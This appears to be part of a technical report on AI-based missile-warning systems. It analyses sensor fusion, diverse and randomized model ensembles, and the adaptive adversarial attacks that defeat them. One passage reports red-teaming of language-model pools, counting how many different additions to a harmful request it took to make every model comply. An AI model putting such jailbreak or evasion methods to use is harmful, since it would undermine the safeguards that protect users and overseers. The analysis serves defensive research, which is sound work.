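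The defense works best when the channels carry much the same information. In the driving task, two of the three channels were depth maps, and the added network correctly recognized undisturbed data 96 percent of the time. In the kitchen videos, where sound and motion carry different information, it did so 67 percent of the time and wrongly flagged a channel in the other third of normal cases. Plume heat and radar echoes share even less information, so they are good independent evidence but hard to check against each other in this way.

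Yang and colleagues also tested only systems with three channels. With two, a contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust, a problem Cheng and colleagues mention too. In missile warning, infrared and radar can disagree even when neither has been attacked, for example during the normal wait for a radar track or when a glider flies low. A useful consistency check would have to account for what each sensor should detect, and when, for each type of weapon.

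Keeping the channels separate until the end is simpler, but it can also reduce accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' driving test, averaging separate models matched joining their features on cars but scored nearly four points lower on pedestrians. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the disturbance needed to change the decision of a two-channel system that combines outputs at the end. The bound rises with each channel's margin of confidence, which is how clearly the channel favors the right answer over the nearest wrong one. This suggests that each sensor's detector has to be good on its own, because one with a small margin gives the other little support.

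### China's interest in fused verdicts

China has built both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it has the equipment to confirm an attack with two distinct sensors. In an April 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Richter and Tom argue that it probably does not require this confirmation, partly because Chinese researchers have put so much emphasis on sensor fusion.

The article's evidence is mostly technical papers. Authors linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang proposed multi-sensor fusion to make missile detection faster and more automatic. In papers from 2017 and 2018, authors affiliated with the Chinese military used AI-assisted models to combine a missile's characteristics, as measured by several sensors, into one output. The article also cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, which found that their authors worried mainly about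 missed detections, an emphasis US military analysts did not share.

Dual phenomenology requires officers to know which sensor a detection came from, and a fused verdict can make that hard to tell. If a model gives a 97 percent probability of attack and every fused feature mixes infrared and radar data, nobody can simply divide the 97 percent between the two sensors. An engineer could blank out one channel and rerun the event, but a model trained on both may behave unpredictably with only one. Richter and Tom worry that operators with only minutes to act would trust a high-confidence fused verdict over agreement between two separate systems.

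Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and speed up detection. Averaging two equally good, independent measurements of a missile's position, for example, cuts the random error by about 30 percent. A fused system can also combine a faint plume and a faint radar echo that would each fall below a separate threshold. It can still give an answer if a sensor fails, whereas a strict AND rule can confirm nothing after the loss of a radar.

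But that answer then depends on one sensor, and the number on the screen may not change. This makes little difference when deciding where to point a radar or when to wake a general, but it is a serious problem when judging whether two independent sources have confirmed a nuclear attack.

According to Richter and Tom, signs that China uses dual phenomenology would include separate algorithms that produce an independent assessment for each type of sensor, evidence that fused results only advise the people who make the assessment, and more discussion of false alarms among Chinese leaders. They find few of these signs in Chinese journals and public debate. They caution, however, that fusion doesn't rule out dual phenomenology, and that secrecy makes it hard to judge China's practice with high confidence.

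The caution is warranted because research papers show what interests engineers, and the ones on fused detection are several years old. A military might well require separate confirmation and keep that requirement secret. The article makes a good case that China is interested in fusing sensor data into a single verdict, but its case that Chinese commanders would act on that verdict without a separate check is much weaker.

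US plans also leave open whether each sensor's data will get a separate verdict before being combined. The Space Force wants FORGE to match infrared detections with radar tracks, which would allow separate verdicts if the software finishes each track before comparing them. The Defense Innovation Unit has requested software that fuses many kinds of data into alerts with confidence scores, which could be built either way.

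### From cars to missiles

Experiments in which one object fooled two sensors are weak evidence that a ballistic missile could be hidden the same way. Cameras and lidar respond to the surface of the same object at the same moment, as do visible and infrared cameras watching a pedestrian, so an attacker can look for one shape that misleads both. Warning satellites detect a missile's exhaust, while radars detect the echo from its warhead, usually minutes apart. Changing one signal does not change the other, so an attacker would probably need to both dim the exhaust and reshape the warhead.

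The single-channel experiments apply better to missile warning because they exploited how software combines data and did not depend on a property that both sensors measure. If a warning system fused infrared and radar features in one network, a large enough error in the infrared channel might produce a false attack report by itself. The attacker would then not have to fake both signals, which is physically hard. The size of the effect is unknown because researchers produced many of the civilian results by editing digital data, whereas an adversary has to work through a real sensor from thousands of kilometers away.

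The choice between a fused model and an AND rule is less clear for hiding attacks, because a well-balanced fused model could be better at detecting a moderately dimmed plume. Separate verdicts would still let officers see that the sensors disagree.

A warning system could use both designs, with a fused model to find faint events early and separate infrared and radar algorithms to confirm them. The radar algorithm would have to work without the infrared result, or an infrared error could affect both. Officers also shouldn't count the fused model's result as another independent source. If the infrared algorithm and the fused model both report an attack but the radar algorithm does not, both reports may come from the same infrared data.

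## Ensembles of differently built models

An **ensemble** combines the outputs of several models into one decision. In missile warning, three teams could each build a filter for infrared tracks, and the system could act on the filters' average score or majority vote. All three filters would use the same sensor's data, so their agreement wouldn't count as dual phenomenology. But if only one filter had a blind spot for some missile, the other two might still catch it.

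The simplest way to combine models is to average them. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the usual ensemble as one that adds the models' scores for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The same input always gives the same totals, so the ensemble is a single model with a fixed decision boundary.

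For example, the first toy detector adds speed and altitude, and the second weights them by 0.9 and 1.1. Averaging the two gives weights of 0.95 and 1.05, so the boundary is still a straight line on the chart. The altered missile with speed 6 and altitude 3.9, which evaded both detectors, scores 9.8 on the average and evades it too.

Adding the third detector, which uses only speed, helps more. If its score is twice the speed, so that it also reports at 10, the average of all three weights speed by 1.3 and altitude by 0.7. The altered missile now scores 10.5, and the ensemble reports it. But an attacker who knows about the average can leave the altitude at 4.2 and cut the speed to 5.4, which scores 9.96. The ensemble doubles the change the attacker needs, from 0.3 to 0.6, but it still has a blind spot in a different place.

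A majority vote also has a fixed decision boundary, made up of pieces of its members' boundaries. An attacker can target it in the same way unless the system picks a member at random or replaces members over time.

### Why separately built models fail together

Long before machine learning became common, software engineers hoped to get independent failures by having several teams write the same program from one specification and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach in 1986 on a problem close to missile warning. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

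The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On the worst tests, eight versions failed. The students had worked separately, but different people made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem.

Machine learning adds further shared causes of error. If the training data contains no examples of some missile, every model trained on it has to guess, and if the data labels an event wrongly, every model learns the error. Models also tend to learn the same fragile patterns, which help classify ordinary examples but which an attacker can easily change. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three networks on the same images from different random starting points and found that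 the networks learned similar features.

Strengthening each model separately can make an attack on one more likely to fool the others. A smooth network, whose output changes little when its input changes slightly, is harder to fool. But Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that adversarial examples also transfer more readily between smoother networks, so smoothness helps an ensemble less than it helps a single model.

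### Training models to differ

Researchers have tried to build the differences in during training. Pang and colleagues' method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains all the models together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong answers while they agree on the right one. Training minimizes

*E* − *α* × *H* − *β* × log det(*M*ᵀ*M*)

Here *E* is the models' total classification error and *H* measures how widely the average prediction spreads its probability. The matrix *M* has one column per model, listing the probabilities that model gives to the wrong answers, scaled to length 1. The determinant, det, is 1 if the columns are all at right angles and 0 if any two are the same. The constants *α* and *β* set how much each term counts.

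Suppose three models each give a track a 70 percent chance of being a missile. If all three put the other 30 percent on solar glare, the determinant is 0. If one puts it on glare, another on an aircraft and the third on a falling satellite, the determinant is 1. Pang and colleagues reason that when the models favor different wrong answers, a change that pushes one model toward a particular wrong answer is less likely to push the others toward it.

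ADP fits missile warning poorly. A detector that outputs only "attack" or "no attack" has just one possible wrong output for each event, so the columns are identical and the determinant is always 0. With three models, the method needs at least four possible outputs to work. Even then, an attacker hiding a missile doesn't care whether the models classify it as glare, an aircraft or a satellite, because none of these triggers a warning.

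Other methods work on the models' weaknesses more directly:

- **Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL)** uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises a model's error fastest. Attackers usually follow it. According to *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021), GAL tries to reduce the overlap between the sets of changes that fool each model. It does so by training the models' gradients to point in different directions.
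- **Transferability Reduced Smooth (TRS)** also separates the gradients, but makes the models smoother at the same time. A gradient describes a model only close to one input, and smoothness makes that description hold further away.
- **DVERGE** finds the fragile patterns that each model relies on and uses them to train the other models, so that they learn not to depend on the same ones.
- **MRBoost** aims for a wide margin of confidence in the right answer. It builds on boosting, in which each new model concentrates on the cases that the earlier ones handle worst.

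GAL, TRS and DVERGE would work with a two-answer detector, and so would MRBoost.

### What happened when attackers adapted

ADP looked strong at first. Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Under one common attack, an ordinary ensemble classified 6.6 percent of the altered images correctly, while the ADP ensemble classified 30.4 percent correctly. ADP added only about 10 percent to training time and lowered the ensemble's error rate on unaltered images from 6.8 to 6.6 percent.

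These attacks had full access to the models but weren't designed around ADP. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that later work showed both ADP and GAL to be weak. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the original tests also left out an adaptive attacker working from a substitute model. A foreign military would be in much the same position, so this is a serious omission for anyone who wants to use ADP in missile warning.

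An earlier experiment had suggested that combining defenses would help little. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three programs for detecting adversarial examples and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. An attacker who knew about all three could still fool the classifier without being flagged. The average change needed to an image rose by about 60 percent, from 0.11 to 0.18 on their scale, but was still too small for a person to notice.

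He and colleagues then tested how well attacks on one detector worked against the others. One detector missed 96 percent and 92 percent of the images designed to evade the other two, so it added little protection. The other two missed only 21 and 18 percent of the images designed to evade that detector. Engineers therefore need to test transfer both ways, since testing only one direction can make a pair look much more independent than it is.

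In the same study, He and colleagues attacked an ensemble in which each specialist model handles a different group of handwritten digits and a generalist handles all ten. For every test image, they found an altered version that made the generalist and all the relevant specialists agree on the same wrong digit, although the designers had expected altered images to split the vote. As with the toy detectors, the ensemble only made the attack harder. The changes had to be about 81 percent larger than those needed to fool a single model.

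*ATHENA* (2020) argues, more hopefully, that weak defenses can make up for one another's weaknesses if there are enough of them and they differ enough. He et al. tested only a few combinations, so their result doesn't rule this out. But anyone making this claim has to show that the combination withstands an attack on all its defenses at once, and several such claims have failed that test.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a weak test that gave a misleading result. The designers of one ensemble reported nearly 40 percent accuracy when attackers could change each pixel by half its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture the same flat gray, and no classifier could then tell the pictures apart, so the score showed that the attack had not worked properly. The cause was gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradient useless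 to the attacker but leaves the blind spots in place.

The same problem recurred in 2024 with a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It feeds several noisy copies of an image, at different resolutions, into one network, takes a prediction from each of several inner layers, and combines the predictions with a rule meant to limit any one layer's influence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the defense with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which left it with 62 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on the harder CIFAR-100.

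Zhang and colleagues then replaced the combining rule with a plain average, designed their attacks against that easier version, and averaged over many runs to cancel out the noise. The attacks used no new techniques, yet they transferred to the real defense and cut its accuracy to 11 and 14 percent. Those are corrected figures. An earlier version of the study overstated the attack because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted.

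The evidence on TRS and DVERGE is less clear. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ADP and GAL after adding adversarial training, which is training on adversarial examples with the correct labels. Each ensemble had three small networks, and the attacks again came from AutoAttack, which is not tailored to any one defense.

| Method | What it makes different | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
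|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities of wrong answers | 84.2% | 36.1% |
| GAL | Gradients | 79.6% | 34.7% |
| TRS | Gradients, with added smoothness | 80.4% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | Fragile patterns | 85.4% | 44.3% |

Adversarial training may account for most of these scores. Li and colleagues also trained a plain ensemble on adversarial examples without any of these diversity methods. It scored 85.5 percent on ordinary images, five or six points more than GAL and TRS. Under a simpler attack, it scored 56.4 percent, while the four diversity methods scored between 42.6 and 48.7 percent. The training procedures differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained-in diversity is a strong defense by itself.

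MRBoost has the best record of the five. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that it is more robust than a single adversarially trained network of the same design, but it needs four to five times as much computation per decision. They also show that a larger single network, also adversarially trained, can match its robustness with the same computation, so MRBoost's advantage may come mostly from size.

These results show that a good score against standard attacks is poor evidence of safety, even when the defense has many parts. But nearly all of these attackers had complete access to the models, so the results do not establish that an ensemble of warning models would be easy to beat without that access.

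### How many attacks it takes to defeat a pool

Testing models one at a time doesn't show how many vulnerabilities they share. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called **systemic adversarial robustness**. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together fool a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models.

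Suppose a pool has 20 models and the chosen share is 85 percent, or 17 models. If one attack fools 12 of them and a second fools another five, two attacks are enough to reach that share, and the measure is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. If every model needs its own attack, the measure is 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85. A low value means the models share blind spots, even if each one is fairly hard to fool.

Finding the smallest set of attacks exactly is impractical for large pools, so the researchers look for one alteration that fools as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat with the rest. This method can use more attacks than necessary and can miss attacks that exist, so its estimate is an upper limit on the pool's true robustness.

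They first built three pools of 20 models that classify handwritten digits. The low-diversity pool used one type of network and the same training data, and varied only the random starting points. The medium-diversity pool also varied the training data and methods. The high-diversity pool added different types of network. At the smallest attack size, the high-diversity pool was substantially more robust than the other two, and it kept an advantage as the attacks grew. Its models were also the most accurate, averaging 99.2 percent, so the variety did not obviously reduce accuracy on this easy task.

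The researchers then trained one larger network as a shared teacher for 20 high-diversity models. They had it label 240,000 images of digits and trained all 20 models further on those labels. The number of distinct attacks needed to fool 85 percent of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed, so testing the models one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

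Language models showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained pools of models on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, then trained two of the pools on Claude Opus 4.6's. They counted how many different additions to a harmful request it took to make every model in a pool comply. In a pool of eight models from five developers, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after the DeepSeek-R1 training and to 3.8 after the Claude training. In a pool of six, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

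Individual models also became somewhat easier to break, so the shared teacher doesn't explain the whole decline. In a third pool, which had ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent and systemic robustness at 85 percent coverage fell by 15 percent.

The measure can mislead when the models vote, because it counts a model as fooled if any one of the attacks fools it. To hide a missile from a two-of-three vote, a single alteration has to fool two models at the same time. A vote gives no protection against an attack that can fool the required share of models by itself, however many models take part, so the useful test is whether any single attack can do that.

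### Warning models with the same teachers

Applying these findings to missile-warning models is an inference, because no one has publicly measured whether those models share weaknesses. But the conditions for shared blind spots seem to be present.

A simulator that fills gaps in the launch data resembles the shared teacher in the digit experiment. If it makes the exhaust of a new booster slightly too bright, every model trained on its output will learn a plume that is too bright, and all of them may miss the real missile. Using different types of network wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the training examples.

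A new filter can also inherit an existing filter's mistakes if engineers train it on tracks that the existing filter labeled. The two would then agree more often than they should, and that agreement could look like confirmation.

Real launches are a better source, but there are only about five a month. Dividing them among three teams would give each team about 20 a year, which might make the models less alike but would probably make each one worse. It seems better to give every team all the launches and require different types of model, especially since the high-diversity digit pool did best.

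Models built by separate contractors can still share blind spots, because the contractors would receive the same government data and specification, might start from the same publicly available network, and would tune their products to pass the same acceptance test. Knight and Leveson's students shared only a specification and still made similar errors.

Differences in the models' inputs would probably be the most useful. One model could classify raw infrared images, another could use a short list of physical features, and a third could be a hand-written program that checks whether the track fits the physics of rocket flight. An attacker would then need one change that affects all three. The models would still share the satellite's data, so a missile too dim for the sensor would evade the whole ensemble.

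Using more varied models can also make secret data easier to recover. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied groups of models that are about equally accurate but reach their answers differently. More diverse groups better limited the transfer of attacks between models, but they also let someone who obtained several of the models reconstruct more of the training data. For a warning system, that data could include satellite observations of foreign missiles.

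### Majority, unanimity or abstention

Designers have to decide what happens when the models disagree. The AND, OR and two-of-three rules work for models as they do for sensors, but models that use the same sensor's data are much less independent than infrared and radar. Designers can also use abstention, where the software answers only if the models agree and otherwise passes the event to a person.

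| Rule for three models | To hide a missile, an attacker must fool | To fake an attack, an attacker must fool | Main cost on ordinary events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report if any model does | All three | One | More false alarms |
| Report if two do | Two | Two | Three models to build and run |
| Report only if all do | One | All three | More missed attacks |
| Abstain unless all agree | All three, or one to force a review | All three, or one to force a review | More events for staff to check |

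The difficulty of an attack depends on how often alterations that fool one model also fool the others, which the table's count of models does not show. If every alteration that fools the first model also fools the other two, fooling all three is no harder than fooling the first.

The closest civilian test of abstention uses images with only two classes. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, trained eight models to decide whether the bubble next to a candidate's name on a ballot was blank or filled. They altered the images with attacks that could query the models but couldn't access their internals, then printed and rescanned them.

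How often attacks transferred between the eight models varied widely. One network misread 41 percent of the printed ballots designed to fool a simple linear model, while another misread at most 1 percent of those designed to fool any other model. Acharya and colleagues chose two very different networks with low transfer between them and required both to agree. The pair resisted at least 99.8 percent of the altered ballots in each of the main tests, while a single network with adversarial training resisted only 77 percent in one of them.

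This is encouraging, because a missile-warning attacker would also face a two-way decision, a real sensor and models it can't inspect. But part of the protection came from printing and scanning, which spoiled many of the alterations. Four of the eight models resisted every printed query-based attack on their own. The attackers could also query the models thousands of times, which a foreign military could not do.

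Acharya and colleagues report that the pair scored 100 percent on ordinary ballots, but this presumably leaves out abstentions. Used separately, the two networks misread 0.39 and 0.71 percent of those ballots, and a pair that must agree can't give the right answer when either network is wrong. If so, the pair would have abstained on about 1.1 percent of ordinary ballots. At the same rate, a pair checking 6,500 missile-warning events a month would send about 70 to staff.

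Missile tracks are probably harder to classify than ballot bubbles, and an ensemble could leave people many more cases to review. Suppose engineers built three filters that each rejected 80 percent of false tracks, as Northrop Grumman's did, and removed a track only if all three rejected it. If the filters always rejected the same tracks, they would still remove 80 percent and leave operators about 1,300 of the 6,500 events. If they rejected false tracks independently, all three would reject only 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), leaving about 3,200.

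Models that differ more are harder to fool at the same time, but they also disagree more often about harmless events. An ensemble that almost never abstains may consist of similar models. Engineers could reduce the extra work these disagreements cause by improving each filter, or by accepting two votes out of three, which gives weaker protection.

Abstention would give an attacker another way to distract staff before a real attack, the danger that Hart and Goldwater raised in 1980. The attacker would only need to cause many harmless events that each fool one model, and wouldn't need to know which model each event had fooled.

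Computation matters less here than in most civilian uses. Running five small models on 6,500 tracks a month would take almost no computing power, although running five large networks on a continuous stream of satellite imagery might take a lot. For the step that removes false tracks, the best rule is probably to hide a track from operators only if every model agrees that it is false. An attacker would then have to fool all the models to make a missile disappear from the screen.

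## Choosing the model or threshold at random

A **randomized ensemble** picks one of several models at random for each decision, so its decision boundary depends on the draw, unlike that of an average or a majority vote. The attacker may know every model and the odds of drawing each one, but has to design the missile before the draw.

Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to choose between the toy detector that adds speed and altitude and the one that uses only speed. Lowering the speed-6 missile's altitude to 3.9, which always fooled the first detector, now works half the time. But cutting its speed to 4.9 fools both detectors, so it works whichever one the coin selects. Randomizing therefore helps less the more often a single change fools every model the system might choose.

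### The case for mixing, and a flawed test

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treated attack and defense as a game in which the defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks a small change to each input, and one side's loss is the other's gain. They asked whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

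If both sides make fixed choices, the game between attacker and defender has no equilibrium, as long as the attacker incurs even a small penalty for making changes. No fixed classifier is best against every attack. The toy detector roughly shows why. When it reports at 10, the attacker alters missiles that score slightly above 10 so that they score below it. The defender's best reply is to lower the threshold and catch them, and the attacker then does the same with missiles that score just above the new threshold.

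Pinot and colleagues later argued that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case. They tested a mixture of two networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Under an attack adapted to the mixture, it classified 55 percent of the images correctly, compared with 42 percent for a single network with adversarial training.

The improvement came from testing with a weak attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack followed the gradient of the models' average error. For simple linear models, this amounts to attacking an imaginary classifier somewhere between the real ones. The attack can then miss an input change that would fool one of the real models.

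For example, suppose the defender chooses with equal probability between a detector that reports a missile if its speed is at least 5 and one that reports it if its altitude is at least 5. A missile has speed 5.5 and altitude 5.5, and the attacker can reduce the two by a total of 0.6. An attack on the detectors' average splits the reduction evenly, so both values fall to 5.2 and both detectors still report the missile. If the attacker instead reduces only the speed, it falls to 4.9 and the first detector misses the missile, so the attack succeeds half the time.

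Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one the system draws most often. For each model, it looks for a change to the input that fools that model, and keeps the change if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. In tests on several network designs, randomized ensembles did worse under this attack than a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag also warned that training models to have different gradients, as GAL and TRS do, can inflate scores on the weaker test, because the average gradient then points further away from each model's own gradient.

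### When mixing two models helps

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when a random draw between two models is worthwhile. They measure each model by its **adversarial risk**, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong after the attacker has made the most damaging change allowed. Let the two risks be *η*₁ and *η*₂. Let *s* be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model, but never both with the same change. Mixing beats the better model if and only if

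*s* > |*η*₁ − *η*₂|

If so, the best odds are always 50/50, and the risk of the mixture is ½(*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *s*). Otherwise the defender should use the better model alone.

With risks of 0.40 and 0.45, the gap is 0.05:

| Share *s* | Risk of a 50/50 mixture | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, the largest possible | 0.225 | Mix |
| 0.20 | 0.325 | Mix |
| 0.03 | 0.41 | Better model alone, at 0.40 |

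The system should draw the two models with equal probability, even if one is better, because on an input where the attacker can fool either model but not both, the attacker will target the one drawn more often. If the system drew one model 70 percent of the time, the attacker would succeed 70 percent of the time on those inputs.

The theorem also explains why the 2020 mixture failed. The attacker could fool its second network on every image (an adversarial risk of 1), so the gap between the two networks was very large. Pinot and colleagues had reported that odds of 90 to 10 worked best, but the theorem shows that those odds cannot be the unique best choice.

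The result holds for any two classifiers and almost any set of allowed changes. This makes it more useful for missile warning than most results about images, because changes to a missile's speed or exhaust don't resemble small edits to pixels. But the value of *s* for real warning models is unknown, and transfer keeps it low. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that making *s* large compared with the two risks is very hard in practice.

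The risk is also an average over inputs, but a state planning an attack can choose its missile. If both models miss even one of its missile types, the state can use that type, and choosing between the models at random offers no protection.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also developed BARRE, a training method that builds better randomized ensembles. These ensembles were about as robust as models trained with adversarial training or MRBoost. They used a fraction of the computation because the system runs only one small model per decision, though that saving matters little for a missile-track filter.

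### When a fixed rule does as well

If the defender can run every model, a fixed rule may make choosing one at random unnecessary. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues studied this question in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023). A short argument is enough to settle the question for a detector that outputs only "attack" or "no attack".

Compare a fair coin between two models with the AND and OR rules applied to the same two models. Suppose the event is a missile that someone is trying to hide:

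- If one change fools both models, the coin, the AND rule and the OR rule all miss the missile.
- If the attacker can fool only one model at a time, the coin misses half the time, the AND rule always misses and the OR rule never does.
- If the attacker can fool neither, all three detect the missile.

For a faked attack, the AND and OR rules switch roles, so OR fails if either model is fooled and AND fails only if both are. In every case, the coin flip's error rate is exactly halfway between those of the two fixed rules, so its adversarial risk is the average of theirs. At least one of the fixed rules must therefore do as well as the coin flip or better. The same reasoning applies to more models and unequal odds, if the fixed rule reports an attack whenever the models that detect one have a combined probability of being chosen above a certain threshold.

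If every input in the example with a risk of 0.325 is a missile, the OR rule's risk is at most 0.20 and the AND rule's is at least 0.45. As with sensors, OR suits a defender worried mainly about hidden missiles, and AND suits one worried mainly about fakes. Flipping a coin is a compromise between the two rules and takes less computation.

In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) give a general procedure for turning a randomized classifier into a fixed one that keeps its robustness. Applying it to an existing randomized defense improved robustness. They add that people want consistent answers in pivotal decisions, which is true of missile warning. If two command posts each made their own random draw, they could classify the same track differently, like the disagreements GAO warned about in the 1980s. A system that randomizes should draw once and send every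 post the same result.

This seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues, who argued that some mixture beats any fixed classifier. The results probably differ because their attacker faces a penalty for making changes, while the argument about AND and OR assumes that changes carry no penalty up to some limit. With a penalty, an attacker might make a change that is sure to work but not one that works half the time. Choosing at random can then deter attacks that would be worthwhile against a fixed rule. Changing a missile is expensive, so the penalty matters a great deal here.

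### Random thresholds

A detector can also keep one model and vary its threshold at random. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný point out that an attacker can evade a fixed threshold by staying just below it. For example, if a server investigates anyone who makes more than a certain number of password guesses per second, an attacker can make slightly fewer and never be caught.

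The toy missile detector has the same weakness when its threshold is fixed at 10. If it instead picks 9 or 10 with equal odds, a missile trimmed to 9.9 passes only half the time. To be sure of passing, the attacker has to trim it to 8.9 and give up more speed or altitude. But with the error rates assumed earlier for those two thresholds, choosing at random would catch 98 missiles in 100 and raise 4 false alarms per 100 harmless events, twice as many false alarms as with a fixed threshold of 10.

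Lisý and colleagues work out how much detection is enough to deter an attack. Suppose an undetected attack is worth *r* to the attacker, a detected one costs *p*, and the random threshold catches it with probability *D*. The attacker expects to gain (1 − *D*)*r* − *Dp*, which is zero or less if

*D* ≥ *r* ÷ (*r* + *p*)

Stronger attacks are worth more to the attacker, so the defender has to catch them more often. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of detection has to rise from 50 percent for the weakest attack to 60 percent for one of medium strength. The ideal strategy in that example chooses at random among infinitely many thresholds, but by the paper's estimate, about 120 would come within 5 percent of the best result.

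For a hidden attack on a nuclear power, *p* is very large because detection could bring retaliation. If the attacker would lose 99 times as much from detection as it would gain from success, a 1 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the attack. An attacker may lose very little when a fake fails. If that loss is a tenth of the gain from success, the system has to reject the fake 91 percent of the time to deter it. Random thresholds are therefore likely to discourage hiding much more than spoofing.

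This reasoning assumes that the attacker knows the odds and weighs them sensibly. To deter adversaries this way, a state would need them to know, or at least suspect, that its thresholds vary, though it could keep the thresholds themselves secret.

Two other game models give similar results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds that the defender must randomize, and should do so among only a small set of simple rules. Each rule sets a threshold on how much the attacker would gain from an event, not on how suspicious the event looks. In missile warning, that might mean a stricter test for tracks that could reach a command center than for tracks headed out to sea. The attacker's best response is to imitate only the normal events with the highest payoff. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also finds that the defender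 should choose randomly among threshold rules.

These results are mathematical, and they depend on gains and losses that nobody knows for a nuclear attack. They still support random thresholds better than the image experiments support random models, because they account for what the attacker gives up to evade detection.

### Random noise and repeated attempts

A system can also randomize by adding noise to the input before classifying it. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the altered input is almost indistinguishable from the original once noise is added to both. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) show in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that a change of size *α* can raise the chance of an error by at most 2Φ(*α* ÷ 2*σ*) − 1, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *σ* is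 twice *α*, the limit is about 20 percentage points.

Unlike a good test score, this limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. On CIFAR-10, models that got over 82 percent of ordinary images right had a guaranteed accuracy of 45 percent against any change up to a certain small size. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and a missile designer has no reason to stay within that size.

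*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness of any random defense. An input that fails against a fixed classifier will fail every time, but against a random one the attacker can submit the same input again and may succeed. The paper calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the classifier answers correctly with probability *p* on each try, it gets *N* tries in a row right with probability *p*^*N*, which shrinks toward zero as *N* grows unless *p* is 1.

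One test compared randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, with a fixed version that used the same noise every time. As the attacker kept trying, the random version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's, even with the 100 noisy copies per decision that the original defense used.

They then tested how much of the protection came from randomness, using attackers with full access to the models. For randomized smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once each used around five noisy copies, so the protection evidently came from the vote among the copies. A second defense, which adds noise and then moves the image back toward typical images, was also nearly as robust with fixed noise as with random noise.

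The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. It kept 88 percent accuracy under attack with random noise and 67 percent with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83 percent, and cycling through three matched the random version. Fixed noise therefore kept about three-quarters of the robustness, but the 21-point loss is not trivial. Part of that difference may be due to the attack having trouble with changing noise, since Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness makes defenses hard to test, as the inflated score of the 2020 mixture shows.

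### Ten missiles or ten fakes

Repeated random draws help whichever side needs only one success. Someone faking an attack can try many times and needs only one fake to work. If the attacker is instead trying to hide a real attack, the draws help the defender, who needs to detect only one of the missiles.

Suppose a trick fools the system with probability 0.3 on each draw, and the draws are independent. The chance of hiding ten missiles is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The chance that at least one of ten fakes succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent.

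These figures change if one draw covers more than one missile or fake. Suppose the ten missiles fly together as one event, while the ten fakes take place on different days:

| How often the system draws | Chance of hiding all ten missiles | Chance that at least one of ten fakes works |
|---|---|---|
| For every missile and every fake | 0.000006 | 0.97 |
| Once per event | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| Once for the whole period | 0.3 | 0.3 |

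Drawing once per event is the worst of these arrangements, because one lucky draw lets the whole raid through while the spoofer still gets ten chances. Designers might choose it without noticing, since it seems natural to use the same model for all the tracks from one raid. Drawing once for the whole period protects better against repeated fakes and is in effect a slow way of replacing models on a schedule.

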